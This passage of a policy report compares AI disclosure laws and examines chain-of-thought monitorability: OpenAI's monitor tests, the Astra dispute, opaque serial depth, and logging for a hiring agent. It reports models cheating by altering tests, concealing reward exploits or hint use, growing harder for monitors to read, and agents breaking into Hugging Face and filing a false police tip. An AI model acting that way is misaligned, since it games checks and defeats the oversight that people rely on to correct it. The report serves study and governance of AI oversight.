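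South Korea requires developers of models above its computation threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry, but not to publish a safety framework. No general statute in US federal law, Japan, the United Kingdom or Singapore requires developers to publish or file any of the three documents. Many developers publish frameworks anyway, partly because of voluntary commitments they made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

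### Loss of control, automated research and internal use

Disclosure about autonomy matters most when a developer lets its models work inside the company. A model might write code, run experiments and help train its successor for months before any customer can use it. A report published on release day would come too late if the model made a serious mistake or evaded its controls during that time.

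| Regime | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so the framework must cover it | Not named | The framework must cover the risks; a state office receives confidential summaries |
| EU code | One of four risks that signatories must always assess | A capability to consider when identifying risks | The framework must take them into account, but no Model Report is due before release |
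| China's filing system | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | Outside the rules for public services |
| South Korea | No specific requirement beyond general risk management | No specific requirement | No separate report |

The EU code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes deception, self-replication and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. A Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the developer plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of AI to do so. These are the most direct disclosure requirements on automated AI research in any of the regimes, but they are voluntary and apply only once the developer is ready to put the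 model on the market.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover internal models earlier. Both laws require transparency reports only when a developer makes a model available to others, but large developers must also send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default. A developer in California can choose another "reasonable schedule" and inform the state, while New York's office must agree to the change. A developer can't avoid the duty by never assessing the risk, because its framework must explain how it assesses internal use and it must comply with that framework.

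The public sees none of these summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers base public disclosures on them, with sensitive content redacted, so that they don't have to write a second report from scratch. The paper does not estimate how much time and money reporting would take. It acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check, but argues that the incentives to mislead are weak because a written record could later expose a false claim. This argument is more convincing for lies than for omissions, since a developer could truthfully summarise the tests it ran without mentioning an obvious test it skipped.

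Some evidence suggests that outsiders can examine internal models without a public release. According to the same paper, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. No law required the companies to provide this access.

### How much developers disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their flagship models, how the models behave and what happens after release. The average score was 40 out of 100 (Stanford University, 2025). The companies fell into three clusters that averaged about 75, 35 and 15, with IBM scoring highest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports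 that companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

The average fell 18 points from 58 in 2024, but that figure exaggerates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators, tightened some existing ones and scored four companies for the first time. If those four had averaged 20 points, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and the newcomers would account for half of the fall. Still, some companies' scores dropped sharply. Meta's went from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, although the stricter indicators may explain part of that drop.

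The index measures openness, not safety. A company could score well by publishing a lot about a dangerous model.

The evidence is worse for agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, but a buyer comparing agents often has only the model's documentation to go on, and a model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently with access to an email account.

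*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether developers tell readers when they change their safety frameworks. It collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. For each material change, it checked whether a reader of the developer's changelog or announcement would learn what had changed and in which direction.

By that standard, 64% of the changes were silent. The figure fell to 30% under a more lenient standard that accepted an announcement naming only the type of commitment. Of the changes the study traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Weakenings were silent 70% of the time, compared with 52% for strengthenings.

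The study counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect, which raises the 75% figure. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A weaker commitment can also be a sensible correction to a rule that did not work. Even so, the lenient figure of 30% is high for documents whose main purpose is to let outsiders hold a company to its commitments.

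The study does not show that the developers broke the law. Many of the revisions predate SB 53, which requires developers to justify material modifications but not to list every change. A developer could publish an honest description of its improved approach to risk without mentioning that it had dropped a particular test. The EU code comes closer to requiring a list, since it calls for a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed, but Zhu argues that it doesn't require developers to identify each changed commitment either.

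Developers can remedy this with little effort by publishing a marked-up comparison with each revision, as Anthropic has done for its main safety framework since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all visible in the comparison. Without it, two of the five would have counted as silent under the strict standard. Developers should also keep old versions online. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

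### Can publication discipline developers?

Supporters of publication expect it to pressure developers into keeping their promises. Once a developer has said publicly what it will do, its employees, competitors, researchers and regulators can compare its conduct with that statement. If the developer would lose money or damage its reputation by breaking the promise, it has a reason to keep it. California's legislature largely relied on this pressure in SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as a "very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to ensure safety and accountability.

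When researchers asked companies for reports for the 2024 transparency index, 14 submitted them, and companies disclosed information they had not published before. Scores fell in 2025, which suggests that attention from researchers may not be enough to sustain the improvement. SB 53 and the RAISE Act add penalties, which companies should find harder to ignore.

Critics reply that companies are setting the standards for their own conduct. One developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in 20% of attempts at a hacking test, while another sets the threshold at 80%. If each then releases, without those safeguards, a model that succeeds in 50% of attempts, only the first has broken its framework and may face a penalty. Penalties for breaking a framework therefore give developers a reason to make weaker commitments.

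The defence is that legislators don't yet know the right number, and publication at least lets people see that one company chose 20% and the other 80%. This is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but it doesn't explain why nobody should review the companies' choices. The EU code partly answers the criticism, because signatories must justify their risk levels and keep their frameworks at least at the state of the art, and the AI Office receives the full text. The criticism applies most strongly to California's SB 53, which has no procedure for approving a framework or rejecting a weak one.

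Disclosure can also become a formality. California's AB 2013, a separate law in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examined early responses. OpenAI posted a short document with general statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google published a similarly brief statement covering generative AI services in products as different as Search, YouTube and Pixel phones. Someone who wanted to know whether a particular model was trained on their work would learn very little from either document.

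This shows that a duty to describe something is not enough. More specific duties could work better, because developers have less room to be vague about five random test samples than about "our approach to data". Even a vague document may be useful later if a regulator has the staff and legal power to obtain internal records, compare them with the document, and ask whether it was misleading.

The last worry is that some details help attackers. If a developer published the exact rules its monitoring software uses to detect requests for help with a biological weapon, people could reword their requests to avoid detection. A precise account of how the developer protects model weights could help a thief. Developers usually address this by giving the full document to a regulator and a redacted version to the public. This works fairly well for a monitoring rule, since the public can learn that monitoring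 exists and how often it fails without learning the rule itself. But it also creates a collection of sensitive documents in a government office, which becomes a target, so California and New York limit which staff may see the internal-use summaries.

Security is a weaker reason for withholding information from the public when the real concern is competition. xAI challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law's required disclosures would give competitors a "roadmap" to how the company develops and trains its models. Keeping that information from competitors may be a legitimate commercial interest, but publishing the kinds of data in a training set would rarely help anyone attack the model. SB 53's requirement that developers give a reason for each redaction is useful because it makes a company state whether it is protecting the public or its trade secrets.

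## Whether a model's reasoning must be readable

The documents in the previous section describe a model in general. A chain of thought comes from a single run, so it might contain the actual reason the hiring agent rejected someone. None of the jurisdictions compared here requires developers to keep chains of thought readable. The closest rule is in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives less readable reasoning as an example of something a developer may need to report to the AI Office.

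People who want a stronger duty argue that readable reasoning shows intentions that actions alone do not, that developers can lose this readability, that competition will not preserve it, and that disclosure would help. Experiments now provide good evidence that readable reasoning is useful and that it can become less readable. It is harder to test whether competition will destroy this readability and whether disclosure would preserve it.

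### What the law requires now

The code's safety chapter mentions chains of thought, though Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act do not. A developer that signs the code must include in its Model Report the information the AI Office needs to understand material changes in systemic risk. The European Commission's examples include "information relevant to assessing the effectiveness of mitigations", such as "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".

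This duty is weak because a signatory can release a model with unreadable reasoning as long as it can still justify the model's risks as acceptable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, says the code turns a research recommendation to report monitorability into a filing to the AI Office. Constantin is right about who would receive the information, but the code is voluntary and mentions legibility only as an example, and the public might never see the filing.

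The code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to their most capable models after release, and to those models' chains of thought, "if available", unless a model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed. Teams that test a model before release should get its chains of thought "as appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code does not explain what appropriate access means in practice. The words "if available" are a bigger problem in the long run, because if a model does more of its reasoning internally, developers have less text to hand over and can give evaluators less access without breaking the code.

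In the United States, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lists readable reasoning among the subjects that a safety framework must cover. They could still create a duty indirectly, because the state can penalise a large developer that promises in its framework to monitor its models' chains of thought and then fails to do so. A developer can avoid that risk by leaving the promise out of its framework.

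US federal law and the general AI rules of China, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore do not require a model's chain of thought to be kept readable. Singapore's voluntary framework recommends testing an agent's reasoning, which assumes there is some reasoning to read. The section on reporting incidents covers the European Commission's questions about monitorability.

### What reasoning can reveal

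Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, mention experiments in which AI systems cheated on a programming task by altering a test so that the existing code would pass, instead of making the code work. Someone who saw only the altered test might take it for an honest correction. A chain of thought that described the plan would reveal the cheating.

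The hiring agent's actions could be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose it sends two applicants identical rejection emails and makes matching database entries. In one chain of thought, the agent compares the applicant's experience with the job requirements and finds it too short. In the other, it notes that the applicant's degree is foreign and goes straight to the rejection.

Early research on faithfulness was discouraging. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In another test, models learned to exploit flaws in how their training awarded points, but in most of the training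 environments they mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

Later work was more hopeful, because copying a hint takes almost no reasoning and a model can do it without writing anything down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, reviewed the evidence in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in January 2026. The review cites studies by Google DeepMind and the evaluator METR, and concludes that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning. For those, the model probably has to use its chain of thought.

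This helps with detecting a long, complicated cyberattack, but less with monitoring hiring decisions, because a model can reject someone for having a foreign degree with no more reasoning than it needs to copy a hint.

### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

The largest set of tests comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December 2025. It contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, a *monitor*, which is usually another language model, tries to work out something about a model's behaviour. There are three types:

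- *Intervention* tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the behaviour changed.
- *Process* tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. Experts list the solutions and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- *Outcome-property* tests use outputs that researchers can check reliably, such as code that cheats on its task. The monitor has to predict the result from the model's reasoning or actions.

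OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor's score is its true positive rate (the share of real cases it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it does not flag). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags 90% of real cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.855.

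OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more computing power helped more when it could read the reasoning. But the results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test for reasoning about telling users what they want to hear.

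These results strongly support the claim that reasoning reveals things that actions don't, at least for the models of 2025. They do not show that monitoring works well enough to rely on. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may increasingly recognise them as tests.

A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the hiring agent handles 10,000 applications and behaves improperly in ten of them. The monitor that scored 0.855 would catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 500 runs in which the agent behaved properly. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. A recruiter could check 509 cases more easily than 10,000, but might start ignoring the warnings after the first hundred.

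### Hidden and summarised reasoning

A model's chain of thought can be readable but hidden from users. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. Its stated reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and its own ability to monitor the model. Anthropic showed the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries with Claude 4. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek R1, can generally read the full chain of thought.

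A summary is a poor basis for an investigation because it can be accurate and still omit the sentence the employer most needs to see. If the hiring agent's full reasoning includes "the degree is foreign, so reject", a summary might include only the fact that the agent compared the applicant's qualifications with the requirements.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI asked a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. The answers helped monitors somewhat, but the new reasoning the model wrote before answering helped more. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that an employer should not treat an agent's explanation as a substitute for its chain of thought.

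Developers also have a safety reason to keep some reasoning secret. OpenAI wants the chain of thought to be a private space in which training does not punish the model for what it writes. If all of that text could be made public, a developer would be under pressure to make it presentable, which would make it less useful for monitoring. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing raw chains of thought.

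This argument against full publication is convincing, but it doesn't explain why the employer should get only a summary. The employer is legally responsible for the rejections, while the developer, which can read the reasoning, has no contact with the applicants. A contract that gave the employer's auditors confidential access to a sample of full chains of thought would put little public pressure on the developer.

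### How readability can fade

In December 2025, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability over two of its largest runs of *reinforcement learning*, the training that rewards a model for good results. It also trained models whose *pretraining* (the initial training on large amounts of text) varied a hundredfold in computation. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI called the extra computation the smaller model needed a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

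Another encouraging result came in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that frontier models had surprisingly little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control decreased quickly with further training and longer reasoning.

The outlook for monitorability had worsened by November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined four influences on monitorability. As proxies, it measured how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how far it can control what it writes in one.

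| Influence | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training on text that models wrote | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

The study measured pretraining by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gave the *i*-th correct token a probability of *pᵢ*, it is

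perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lowering perplexity is one of the main ways developers make models more capable.

This makes the finding hard to act on, because a developer can avoid a risky architecture but will not want to avoid making its model better at predicting text. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can control its text may never use that ability to hide anything. But OpenAI concluded that the results together indicate that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

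Outside tests also indicate that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute.

### The Astra dispute

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built the model with a technique called *recurrent depth*. A model normally passes its input through a stack of layers once for each token. With recurrent depth, it passes the input through some of those layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The report relied on an anonymous source, according to Hashim. Kahn (2026) wrote that the technique applied to only part of the model's architecture.

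OpenAI disputed the report but confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reported OpenAI's position that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design. In Astra's system card, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour and rules out architectural changes as the cause.

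| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor | OpenAI, in its system card | Confirmed |
| Part of Astra uses recurrent depth | *The Information*'s anonymous source | OpenAI disputed the report, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny using recurrence |
| Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" | Pachocki, on social media | OpenAI's figure; it gave Hashim no further detail |
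| Architectural changes did not cause the decline | OpenAI, in its system card | OpenAI's conclusion; critics are unconvinced or think the alternative is worse |

The evidence of decline is also limited, since it comes mostly from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. A model that misbehaves less often but is harder to catch could be safer or more dangerous than its predecessor, depending on how serious the remaining misbehaviour is.

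Pachocki's figure was less reassuring than it sounded. Depth limits how many steps a model can take before it writes something, but is a poor measure of how much it achieves in those steps. A more capable model might solve a problem in 100 steps that GPT-4 could not have solved in 200. OpenAI's own explanation supports this. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to the models becoming more intelligent.

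*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review of the system card, argues that the problem is worse if it comes from intelligence itself than if it comes from the architecture, because a developer can abandon an architecture, but greater intelligence would make every developer's models harder to monitor. The review also notes that OpenAI did not consider changes in its training data, which may now include many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

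The November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, which complicates OpenAI's account. The study does not prove that Astra's architecture had this effect, and nobody outside OpenAI could determine whether it did from what OpenAI had published in September.

### Whether competition will preserve it

Developers have commercial reasons to let readability decline. Hashim explains that recurrent depth can get better performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Keeping reasoning easy to monitor instead carries a "monitorability tax", because a smaller model that thinks for longer uses more computing power and may keep the customer waiting. An employer that never sees the chain of thought is unlikely to pay extra for a more readable one.

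Developers also benefit from readable reasoning. It has helped OpenAI catch misaligned behaviour while training a model, and OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that its models are safe. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". But it did not define the limit, according to Gizmodo, so nobody else can tell how close the next model is to it.

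The Frontier Model Forum proposes four norms for the industry:

- develop and publish evaluations of monitorability, and report the results in model cards where appropriate;
- all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice";
- all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods of understanding models are equally good;
- treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

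It is encouraging that competing developers could agree on these through their own industry body. The weakness is the condition "all else equal", because two designs rarely match in cost and performance, and developers face the most pressure to give up readability when they don't. The forum does give one example of a real sacrifice, in which a developer rejects a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It leaves open what a developer should do when the gain is large.

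Pachocki seems to doubt that companies can solve this alone. In September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to Mills, Pachocki also told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor and that OpenAI was discussing possible standards with outside organisations. A sceptic could reply that the call for coordination was convenient, since it came three days after the release of a less monitorable model.

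Competition could therefore plausibly make models' reasoning less readable, but nobody has proved that it will. OpenAI denies that it traded readability for performance in Astra, and no major developer has announced that it would do so.

### What developers could disclose

The Astra dispute shows why disclosure might help. Researchers had to rely on a leak and a social media post to judge whether one of the world's most capable models had changed. Regular measurements would have let them compare Astra with earlier models and let other developers check whether their own models showed the same decline.

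Davies and Bearman propose that developers give qualified third parties access to chains of thought and publish four indicators, two on the quality of the text and two on how well monitoring works. The right-hand column shows how each indicator might apply to the hiring agent.

| Indicator | Roughly what it measures | A test on the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Whether the chain of thought reads like ordinary language | Can a recruiter follow it? |
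| Faithfulness | Whether it reflects what produced the answer | If changing the country of a degree changes the decision, does the text mention the degree? |
| Detection | How often a monitor catches misbehaviour | How many known cases of unfair rejection does the monitor flag? |
| Uplift | How much the chain of thought adds to other evidence | How many of those cases would it miss if it saw only emails and database entries? |

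Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclose. None of the three covered all four indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that any single indicator is impossible to publish. The published numbers may not be comparable, since each company can choose its own tests.

Shared tests would help with that. In April 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's suite and code for calculating the score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposed having a language model rate chains of thought for *legibility* (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and *coverage* (whether it contains everything a person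 would need to reach the same output). For example, "Not a good fit, so reject" is perfectly legible but has almost no coverage.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wants developers to disclose facts about architecture as well. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) adopts a measure from Google DeepMind called *opaque serial depth*. This is roughly the longest sequence of computing steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can complete without producing readable text.

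For a simplified example, count each layer of a model as one step:

1. A model with 100 layers uses each layer once, then writes a token. Its opaque serial depth is 100.
2. The developer changes the model so that it runs 50 of those layers three times per token. The depth is now 50 + (3 × 50) = 200.
3. The developer then lets the original model pass its internal state directly into another round of computation, and it completes 20 rounds before writing anything. The depth is 20 × 100 = 2,000.

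The change in step 2 doubles the room for unwritten reasoning, and the change in step 3 multiplies it by 20. A real calculation would also count the steps inside each layer.

Redwood Research asks developers to do three things:

- report the rough range of opaque serial depths across all their *near-frontier* models, with outside verification. This includes unreleased prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier;
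- share their evidence about monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments;
- publish a policy that explains which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is acceptable, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

Including prototypes is sensible, because a company can drop a design more easily before it has spent heavily on it. But depth measures only the room for hidden reasoning, and a model can become harder to monitor without getting deeper, which is what OpenAI believes happened with Astra. Redwood Research calls depth a proxy and suggests also tracking whether a model's abilities without a chain of thought grow unusually fast compared with its overall abilities. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover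 (2026) asks every frontier developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how perplexity relates to the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought.

These disclosures would give regulators and competitors early warning that a model's reasoning was becoming less readable, but they would not make it readable. Someone would still have to decide how much decline is too much.

### Accountability

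Another argument for readable reasoning concerns accountability after something goes wrong. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Winter and Cullen O'Keefe argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability. The article opens with incidents from that summer, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a police department.

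Suppose that for a week the hiring agent rejects every applicant with a foreign degree. The employer may have written a careless instruction, the developer's model may be biased, or an applicant may have hidden text in a CV telling the agent to reject competitors. The rejections would look the same in all three cases. A readable chain of thought might refer to the employer's instruction or the hidden text, which would help a court decide who should pay.

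Accountability does not always depend on readable reasoning. When an employer uses an AI agent in hiring, the law can hold the employer responsible to applicants whatever the agent's reasoning was, and let the employer and the developer argue afterwards about who pays. Such a rule also gives the employer a reason to buy a model with readable reasoning. The argument for requiring readable reasoning is strongest where a legal rule depends on intention or knowledge, or where investigators need to know what caused a failure to prevent it from happening again.

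### Governing acts instead

A rival view is that the law should govern what AI systems do, not how they reason. A chain of thought affects people only if it leads to an action, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. Rules about actions also apply to any architecture, including one that writes no chain of thought. And the scaffolding can record actions independently of the model, whereas the model itself writes its chain of thought.

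Discrimination law already relies partly on outcomes. In the EU, the UK and the United States, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group without good justification, even if nobody intended it. An investigator can look for such a practice by comparing rejection rates, without knowing what anyone was thinking. The argument for checking outcomes is strong in hiring, where simple unfair decisions may leave no trace in the reasoning.

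Statistics are less useful when a single act, such as disabling a security system, can do great damage, because overseers can't wait for a pattern of similar acts. The agent's reasoning may reveal the plan in time to stop it. In OpenAI's results, monitors that saw only actions and outputs usually missed more or raised more false alarms than monitors that could read the reasoning. An action can also look innocent until later steps reveal its purpose.

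The two approaches are compatible in practice. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of actions, outputs and other available evidence, so the definition does not depend on a chain of thought. Redwood Research likewise advises monitors to look at actions as well as reasoning. Proponents of the rival view are right that legal responsibility should rest on acts, and that a law that depended entirely on readable reasoning might soon be obsolete. But neither point means that developers should be free to let a useful source of evidence disappear without telling anyone.

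### Trade secrets

Developers can object that disclosing their architecture would help competitors. A large jump in opaque serial depth, for example, might reveal that a company had found a way to make recurrent designs work. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would involve sharing some intellectual property, but considers the public interest more important.

It also limits what companies would have to reveal. A developer could report depth as a rough multiple of a public model's depth. Outside verifiers could interview employees without seeing the architecture, as long as the employees had a way to report false statements. Pachocki voluntarily published this kind of multiple when he compared Astra with GPT-4, so OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it is too sensitive to publish.

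Raw chains of thought are more sensitive than detection rates because competitors can train models on them. Developers can avoid most of this risk by giving evaluators confidential access, and the EU code already protects commercially confidential information that evaluators receive. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to limit who reads the reasoning, but not to withhold a detection rate.

### The risk of training for acceptable text

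The most serious objection is that a mandate could make a model's reasoning less informative. Suppose a regulator fined developers whenever a chain of thought contained a discriminatory remark. Developers would train their models to stop writing such remarks. The hiring agent might go on rejecting people with foreign degrees while its reasoning discussed only experience and skills. The regulator would see fewer violations, but the chain of thought would no longer show why those applicants were rejected.

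Developers can create this problem by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had unintentionally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found OpenAI's evidence largely but not entirely reassuring. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

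A complete ban on training the chain of thought could block useful methods. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of *process supervision*, in which developers reward good intermediate steps as well as good results. The Forum accepts that future research might favour this method even if it makes chains of thought harder to monitor.

Training can also make chains of thought more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought carries information about its own output. They use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

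I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here *C* is the chain of thought, *Y* is the output, and *H* is uncertainty measured in bits. Suppose the hiring agent rejects half of all applicants, so the uncertainty about each decision is one bit. If a reader can always tell the decision from the agent's reasoning, the mutual information is one bit. If the agent writes "I have considered this application fairly" every time, a reader learns nothing about the decision and the mutual information is zero.

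The method needs no monitor and no labelled examples of bad behaviour, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped models whose reasoning nobody had degraded.

This weakens the claim that any pressure on the text must backfire. But text can predict a decision perfectly without explaining it, as "I will reject this applicant" does. The method also has not yet been shown to work in the largest commercial models, so it would be too early to write it into law.

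A safer duty would require developers to run shared tests, report any decline in the results and let outside evaluators read samples of the reasoning in confidence, but developers would not be fined for what a model had written. Developers could still train models to do well on the tests. Evaluators could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and changing them regularly.

### What the employer can do

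No law compared here requires the employer or the developer to keep the hiring agent's reasoning readable, and none of the general AI rules covered so far gives a rejected applicant a right to read it. An employer that wants full chains of thought can choose an open-weight model or negotiate access with the developer, but the text may not give the real reason for a decision.

The employer can test that assumption by changing one detail at a time. Suppose it submits 1,000 test applications twice, once with a domestic degree and once with an equivalent foreign one. The agent accepts 40 of the applicants with the domestic degree but rejects them with the foreign one, and never does the reverse. The chain of thought mentions where the degree came from in ten of those 40 rejections. The employer then knows that the agent treats foreign degrees unfairly, and that someone who only read the agent's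 reasoning would have missed three-quarters of the cases.

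## Instructions, logs and human oversight for deployed agents

A recruiter who relied on the hiring agent's written reasoning could miss most of its unfair rejections. A log of the agent's actions would at least let the recruiter compare how it treated different applicants, and a recruiter with the power to stop the agent could do so before anyone had worked out the cause. Under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which will cover hiring from 2 December 2027, the provider must give the deployer instructions, the system must be able to keep a log, and people must be able to oversee it.

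### Instructions for the deployer

The text of the law in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to come with "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions for use. They must cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose, and known circumstances in which it could threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights;
- how accurate it is, how the provider measured this, and what could make it less accurate;
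- any changes the provider planned when it first assessed the system;
- the measures for human oversight, including tools that help people interpret the output;
- maintenance and software updates;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The provider must describe how the system performs for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", which seems clearly to include hiring agents. For example, the provider might tell recruiters that in tests the agent wrongly rejected 4% of qualified applicants with domestic degrees and 9% of those with foreign degrees. This would be more useful than a warning that "outputs may contain bias", which recruiters could not act on.

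Because the employer built the agent for its own use, its engineers would write these instructions for its recruiters. The instructions still serve a purpose, since the recruiters who supervise the agent did not build it. The model's developer has no duty under Article 13 because it does not provide the hiring system.

### A log of one rejection

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. For the hiring agent, part of a log might look like this:

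| Time | Instruction or tool call | Data read | Authority | Approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Instruction to screen applicants for a payroll job | Job requirements | Recruitment manager | Manager started the run | Run 114 began |
| 09:02:10 | Open application 2231 | CV and degree certificate | Permission to read applications | None needed | File opened |
| 09:02:31 | Save assessment | Same file | Permission to score applications | None needed | Score of 41; the cut-off is 50 |
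| 09:02:35 | Send rejection | Name and email address | Permission to reject below the cut-off | None requested | Email sent |
| 14:10:05 | Recruiter reopens application 2231 | Full application | Recruiter's own role | Recruiter | Rejection reversed |

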